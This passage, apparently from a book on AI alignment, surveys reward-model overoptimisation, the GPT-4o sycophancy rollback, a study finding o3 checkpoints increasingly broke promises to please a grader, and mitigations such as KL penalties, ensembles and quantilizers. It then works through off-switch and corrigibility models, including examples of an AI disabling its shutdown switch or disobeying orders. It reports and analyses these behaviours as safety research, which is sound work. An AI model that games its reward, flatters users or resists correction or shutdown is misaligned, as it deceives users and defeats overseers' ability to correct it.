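The researchers treated the scores of the large "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

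The researchers measured how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. The gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain reaches its maximum of 1 at $d=2$, which takes about 150 answers per question, and falls back to zero at $d=4$. If a better proxy halved $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ unchanged, the maximum gain and the value of $d$ where it occurs would both double.

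Larger proxies helped. Under reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxies grew, while one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies hardly did better than chance. The best-of-$n$ curve, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of true value, as in the earlier table of top scores, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

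The proxies were trained to predict another reward model, so the experiment covers errors in learning from labels but not cases where the labels misrepresent what people want. The total damage in a real system could therefore be larger than the curves suggest.

### What later studies changed

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

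Overoptimization also appears when developers replace the reward model with rubrics. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, after about 240 steps. By step 600, its proxy score had risen to 72%, but its gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Optimising a simplified measure does not always lead to overoptimisation, although a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats it as a general consequence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the best one. The same paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among finished answers, where true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and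 then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy overrates the answers that optimisation selects relative to the rest.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, and the developers have $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true value is at most

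$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those. Moving further than about $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

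Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Raising $M$ from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and again used no human raters.

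### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented failure affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused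 too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users received the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

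That trial was a weak check on the new reward signal. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well on it whether or not it deserved that approval. The expert testers were more useful because their judgement did not depend on those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and, starting on Monday, restored the previous version over about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block launches over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

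### Learning to please the grader

In the GPT-4o case, the reward signal favoured the wrong answers. A different failure is possible even if the grader, the system that scores answers during training, is always right. Suppose it rewards honest answers in every training example. One model might learn to answer honestly, and another to predict what the grader rewards and do that. Both get full marks, so training does not favour one over the other, and a more accurate grader would not change that. They behave differently only when the grader is absent, or when the second model predicts that the grader rewards something other than honesty.

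Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and describe how they measured it in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the company's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ, and the size of the difference shows how much the grader's supposed preference affects what they write.

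The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an imaginary European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training.

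The same trend appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

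In each case, the documents said that the company's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore more honest when the leaders supposedly did not want honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This supports the method, but the main finding comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was also smaller and less certain in some tests, and the extra training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results do not show that the released o3 behaves like this.

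### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most common protection is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. It keeps the policy's answers similar to the ones people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. With either method, developers need to know how far to let the policy move, and in practice they have no gold score to guide them. They rely instead on tests of the reward model. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same labelling budget, these tests predicted regret better when they covered more answers per question.

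A low KL divergence can be falsely reassuring. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a set of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points.

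A standard inequality implies that a divergence of 0.01 over whole answers could change accuracy on the same questions by at most about 7 percentage points. Part of the early fall may therefore be chance, or the logged figure may be an average per word, which understates how much a long answer has changed. Developers need to know what the logged figure measures for a limit on divergence to protect people.

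### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

Developers can also train several reward models and be suspicious of answers that the models score differently. Because the models have been trained on similar data, they tend to give familiar answers similar scores, but each extrapolates differently to unfamiliar ones. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
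|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Unusual | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

A system that maximises the models' average score chooses the unusual answer, while one that maximises the lowest score chooses the familiar one. The second rule is pessimistic because following it means acting as if the least favourable model is right.

Pessimism has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward function can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right answers. They also cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which, according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

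Ensembles cannot detect an error that all their members share. If raters never saw that an installation had failed, every model trained on their ratings will overrate hidden failures, so even the lowest score will be high. Relying on the lowest score also rejects excellent but unusual answers. Running several models takes more computation than running one, although developers can reduce this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model.

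### Fresh feedback during training

As a policy changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Developers can respond by pausing, asking people to compare the new answers, and retraining the reward model before they continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should increase by

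$$\beta\,d\log k$$

Two rounds would add $0.69\,\beta d$ and four would add $1.39\,\beta d$, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same benefit. This estimate assumes the constants stay the same between rounds and the distances are additive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also reliable, whereas policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

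New comparisons correct the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but not flaws in the preferences themselves. More thumbs-up ratings from people who enjoy flattery would only have trained GPT-4o to match that taste more closely. Comparisons also take time and money to collect, which limits how often a developer can repeat the process.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the more radical step of no longer looking for the highest-scoring action. Her quantilizer, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top share $q$, such as the top 1%.

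Picking from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was before. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and $c(a)\ge0$ is the harm the action does, then

$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 is catastrophic. In the worst case, the estimated utility overrates every catastrophic action enough to put it in the top 1%. A system that picks at random from that top 1% then has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing a catastrophic action, whereas a system that maximised the same estimate might choose one every time. This limit on the risk holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the harm is.

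The table shows how much this protection reduces expected value in the earlier example, where true values and errors are both normal with variance 1. The expected values exclude the rare catastrophes.

| Actions the system picks from | Expected true value | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary actions | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1 in 100 |
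| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1 in 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | Certain |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less value than the step before, from 1.24 for the first to 0.42 for the last. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a similar guarantee. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions is catastrophic, a sample of 100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of containing a catastrophic one, so a system that picks the best of the 100 also has a risk of at most 1 in 100. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker, because it limits the average change in probabilities rather than the largest. Best-of-100 sampling has a divergence of about 3.6, but another policy with the same divergence could raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 47%.

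The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions are already dangerous, or if a model of human behaviour gives too much probability to strange ones, multiplying the risk by 100 may be unacceptable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The risk builds up over many decisions. A system with a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe per decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 100 independent decisions, compared with 1% for someone acting normally. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

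The inequality that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its benefit. If researchers using their usual methods had one chance in a billion of finding a particular cure for cancer, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% of their possible plans would have at most one chance in 10 million of finding it. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well than to the unprecedented tasks for which ambitious value learning was proposed.

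## Acting while uncertain about what people value

KL penalties, ensembles and quantilizers limit the damage from optimising an imperfect estimate of people's values. A system can also remain uncertain about those values and use that uncertainty to decide when to act, ask, wait or stop. For example, the robot in the study asked its owner about the papers because the benefit of the answer outweighed the trouble of asking. Assistance games extend that calculation to people and machines that respond to each other over time.

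### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game with two players, a person and a robot:

$$\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

The states $S$, transition probabilities $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ work as in a Markov decision process, except that each transition depends on both the person's action, from $A^H$, and the robot's, from $A^R$. A parameter $\theta$ from the set $\Theta$ describes what the person wants, and the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on it. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, but both players try to maximise the same reward.

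The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game corrects two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copies a person's taste for coffee might try to get coffee for itself, when it should fetch coffee for the person. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. The person would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are.

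The robot asks questions and the person teaches when doing so raises their shared reward, though the rules of the game require neither. The robot asks if the answer should improve its help by enough to outweigh the reward lost by asking. It waits if the person's next move will be informative and the delay loses little reward. The person gives up a little reward now if this will lead to better help later.

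In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.49$, someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

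People who teach in this way break the assumption that they act as if nobody were watching, but the robot can still benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Its regret was lower after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that simply maximised reward.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. The planning is simplified by the fact that the best robot policy depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor, and used the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal when only the person knows the recipe. These solutions assume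 that the person and the robot can agree on their policies beforehand. Real users will not have studied the robot's policy, and may not act as it requires.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write an objective down, even if they write it badly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence about the one its designers intended. They assumed that designers usually write something that works in the environments they have in mind:

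$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights the designers wrote, $w^*$ the weights they intended, and $\tilde M$ the environment they were thinking of. The expectation is the intended reward for the path $\xi$ that a robot with weights $\tilde w$ would take in $\tilde M$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path. Given a prior over $w^*$, Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for the weights the designers intended.

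In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the written reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. But any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in the lava-free environment the designer had in mind, so the robot can infer that the written function gives no information about how the designer values lava.

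A robot that is uncertain about what people value still has to use that uncertainty sensibly. If it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, the average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will still take a short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each square by the lowest reward that any of its sampled reward functions gave it, which led it to go round the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward function literally, even when it had no separate feature for lava. The task was much harder when the designer's reward function relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

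This caution also makes the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The worst-case rule also depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. An option that scores zero under every candidate will beat any option that scores below zero under even one. The researchers expected that robots would eventually need to ask designers about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them. Their method also assumes that designers make random errors and that the robot's features can express roughly what the designers intended.

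### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In their game, an AI is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If the person allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the advantage of deferring is

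$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20. The table shows the expected value of each option for two levels of confidence. The numbers are invented.

| The AI's choice | 60% sure that the action is good | 95% sure that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
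| Defer to someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Deferring to someone who is never wrong is the best option in both columns, because that person stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs the AI has, as long as it gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The result depends on the link between the person's choice and the action's value. If the switch operated at random, deferring would be a mixture of acting and stopping, and could never beat the better of the two.

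When the person makes mistakes, the AI defers only while it is unsure enough. With an error rate of 20%, it acts without permission once its confidence exceeds about 89%, and switches itself off without asking if its confidence is below one third. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper derives a general formula:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

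$P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess, and $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the chance of permission rises with the action's value. The first term is larger when the AI is less certain and when the person's decisions track the action's value more closely. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

An AI can be right to ignore an unreliable person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery with no adult on board, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an AI that is 95% sure what a competent adult wants, when it should be less sure, will ignore that adult too, because it treats its own judgement as more reliable than theirs.

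Designers could make an AI less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then perform worse. If the action has a 95% chance of being good but the AI believes the chance is only 60%, it will defer to the error-prone person and get 7.4 on average instead of 8.5. The researchers found that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

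### Obedience declines as the AI learns

The off-switch game is played once, whereas an assistant receives many instructions and learns from each. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and can disobey. If its model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, because it can refuse them. Over time it comes to follow an order only when that is the best available action.

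In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell concluded that we should expect a learning system that starts out open to human control to lose its incentive to stay that way. He also argued that people want an off switch mainly because they will probably fail to tell a system about everything they care about.

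Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this concern. A robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features was much less harmful, because the robot was more obedient at first and still learned to outperform simple obedience. Designers who are unsure which features to include should therefore include more.

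The same paper proposes a test for missing features. A robot with the right features can nearly always find a reward function that makes any single order the best choice. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can find such a function for each one. If it often can't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the value lost to missing features, but ten routine orders would not reveal a missing feature that matters only in an emergency.

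A machine can also defer too much. Hadfield-Menell's example was Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word, which kept asking people whether they wanted help until it became a joke. When a machine should refuse an order is still an open question. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that people should be able to reject some refusals because machines are sometimes wrong.

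### When the AI's model is wrong

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty about values makes a system corrigible only if the rest of its design is correct. People most need to be able to shut a system down when something has gone wrong with it, and the same fault may remove the system's reason to let them.

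In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50 because $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates $2+52\theta$ instead. A faulty robot therefore calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says about $\theta$. The fault coincides with $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the robot does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the person gives.

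An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If its designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can always order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take a route without a switch if one leads to its goal.

Designers could reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot will shut itself down at once. If the reward only matches what the robot expects from carrying on, as in Armstrong's proposal for indifference, the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch will make the robot avoid it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the entire prior and reward function being right. This is sensible, but the examples show that such a component is not enough if the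 robot can work around it.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even to an AI that starts out very uncertain. The AI defers because people know something it doesn't, but it could instead resist being switched off, learn everything it can from people, and then act on what it has learned. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this the problem of fully updated deference.

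The off-switch game can include this option. Suppose the AI is 60% sure the action is good, and can disable the switch and find out by other means whether it is, which lowers its payoff by $c$. It then acts only if the action is good, so this plan is worth $6-c$. Deferring to the person who errs 20% of the time is worth 3.2, so the AI disables the switch whenever $c$ is below 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information in their game.

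In this example, the person loses nothing when the AI disables the switch, because one of the AI's two candidate values is correct. Disabling the switch is dangerous when all the candidates are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want the universe filled with either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers rush to switch it off, it learns that blue paperclips were the wrong guess. But it expects to do better by finding out which of the other two they want than by letting them stop it. It therefore resists, asks about their favourite colour, and makes red paperclips.

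According to the same blog post, Russell replied that the AI in this story is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the AI would keep asking permission and choosing cautious actions. Gathering more information is itself an action that the AI can announce, and it has no reason to hide this plan unless it already knows what people would decide. Russell added that an AI with slightly wrong values could still be a great benefit. If people get 99.9% of the utility that a perfect AI would have provided, they will probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

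Yudkowsky answered that an AI could stop deferring while still uncertain, if it expected that further evidence wouldn't resolve its remaining doubts. It could also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people can currently write down would end up far from human values. People would have no need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but they couldn't correct the AI if they had made a mistake in the rule.

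Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If it couldn't, Russell's argument works. A broad prior is not enough to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the true reward function can start with a reasonable probability and never become more probable relative to the alternatives. The AI's model of human behaviour also has to be right. An AI that assumes people are biased against admitting what they like can explain away their protests.

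Russell's figure of 99.9% describes how well people do once the AI has optimised its estimate, and an estimate that is nearly right on average can still give a terrible result. The objection is therefore best understood as a limit on what uncertainty can achieve. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept correction while it still has much to learn from people, which could be valuable for assistants of modest ability. The AI still needs a learning rule that eventually leads to the right values.

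### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in a version of the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

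An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, and another predicts what the player will do next. The system then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

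With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the player alone.

These results might not have held with real people if the human model was misspecified, so the researchers compared eight models using recordings of five people playing. The model closest to Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions very badly and built far faster than they did. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted their actions much better and worked at about their speed. The table shows results with that model as the simulated player, and ratings from a separate study with real players. The fine-tuned assistant had learned to imitate an expert human helper.

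| Assistant | Simulated player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it would remove the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when raters would have to judge single movements. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than the method behind current chatbots.

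### Results from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. With 20 possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{30}$ pairs of policies, so the players can't try them all.

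If both players follow the algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, or $T^{-1/2}$ if the players agree on a code in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share.

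The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a particular algorithm. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, so it can learn which responses work without working out what the person wants. An assistant that gives career advice would not get that feedback for years, if at all.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified games in which a person can reveal their goal with a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks and have stacked the first two. Shape A, which has a square side, needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially assigns it a probability of only 20%.

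The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would have to do this, while someone who wanted B could equally well have put it on top. A robot that assumes people ignore it therefore raises the probability of A to $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.5)$, or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started with the top instead, the robot would have assigned B a probability of 1, so the person can't get shape A with either move.

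A robot reasons differently if it expects people to teach it. It infers that somebody who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that unmistakably signals B, and that a block at the side must therefore mean A. The robot then builds whichever shape the person signals, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works whenever each goal has its own signal and sending the signal has no downside. They do not cover games in which one action suits several goals, which they leave to future work.

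The method relies on people using the signals. Suppose the robot's starting probabilities are right, but people who want B choose between the side and the top at random. The robot will then build the wrong shape for half of them, or 40% of all users, compared with 20% for the robot that assumes people ignore it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome. This is an advantage for people who use it often enough to learn the code, but the other robot would serve a first-time user better.

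### From building games to general assistants

The Minecraft game has an enormous number of possible goals, but each is a house on a small grid, and the researchers could score every block exactly. The reward covers only blocks. A player who enjoys building might prefer an assistant that does less, but the assistant could never learn this because a blueprint can't include that preference. General assistants would encounter many preferences that their rewards leave out, as well as people whose goals conflict or change.

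Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train language models with assistance games. The assistant's actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would use the task description to judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on a goal it couldn't see. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would have the real task description.

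This is most promising for programming, where the goal could be a set of tests hidden from the user. An assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. For tasks without such tests, training would optimise the judge's assessment as a proxy, and someone would have to write a good description of the task before training began. People can describe a program they want much more completely than they can describe their values.

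## Whether language models have already learned human values

Researchers designed most value learning methods for systems that initially know almost nothing about people, but language models already know a great deal. To predict the next word in novels, advice columns and arguments, a model has to learn what people want, regret and blame each other for. If somebody tells a current chatbot that Nina means to save £300 a month but keeps spending it, the chatbot will probably answer that she wants to save but gives in to temptation.

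Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations are not enough to distinguish people's values from their mistakes. Text helps because it contains people's judgements about which actions are mistakes. A model that learns to predict those judgements picks up the normative assumptions that people share, without anyone having to list them. The theorem still holds, since somebody must decide to treat the judgements as correct, but making that decision is much easier than cataloguing every human bias.

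### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was good news for one part of the alignment problem. Barnett started from the claim that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had expected value specification to be hard. Barnett used the term to mean producing a function that people can actually use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that could grant a wish to get one's mother out of a building without keeping her safe.

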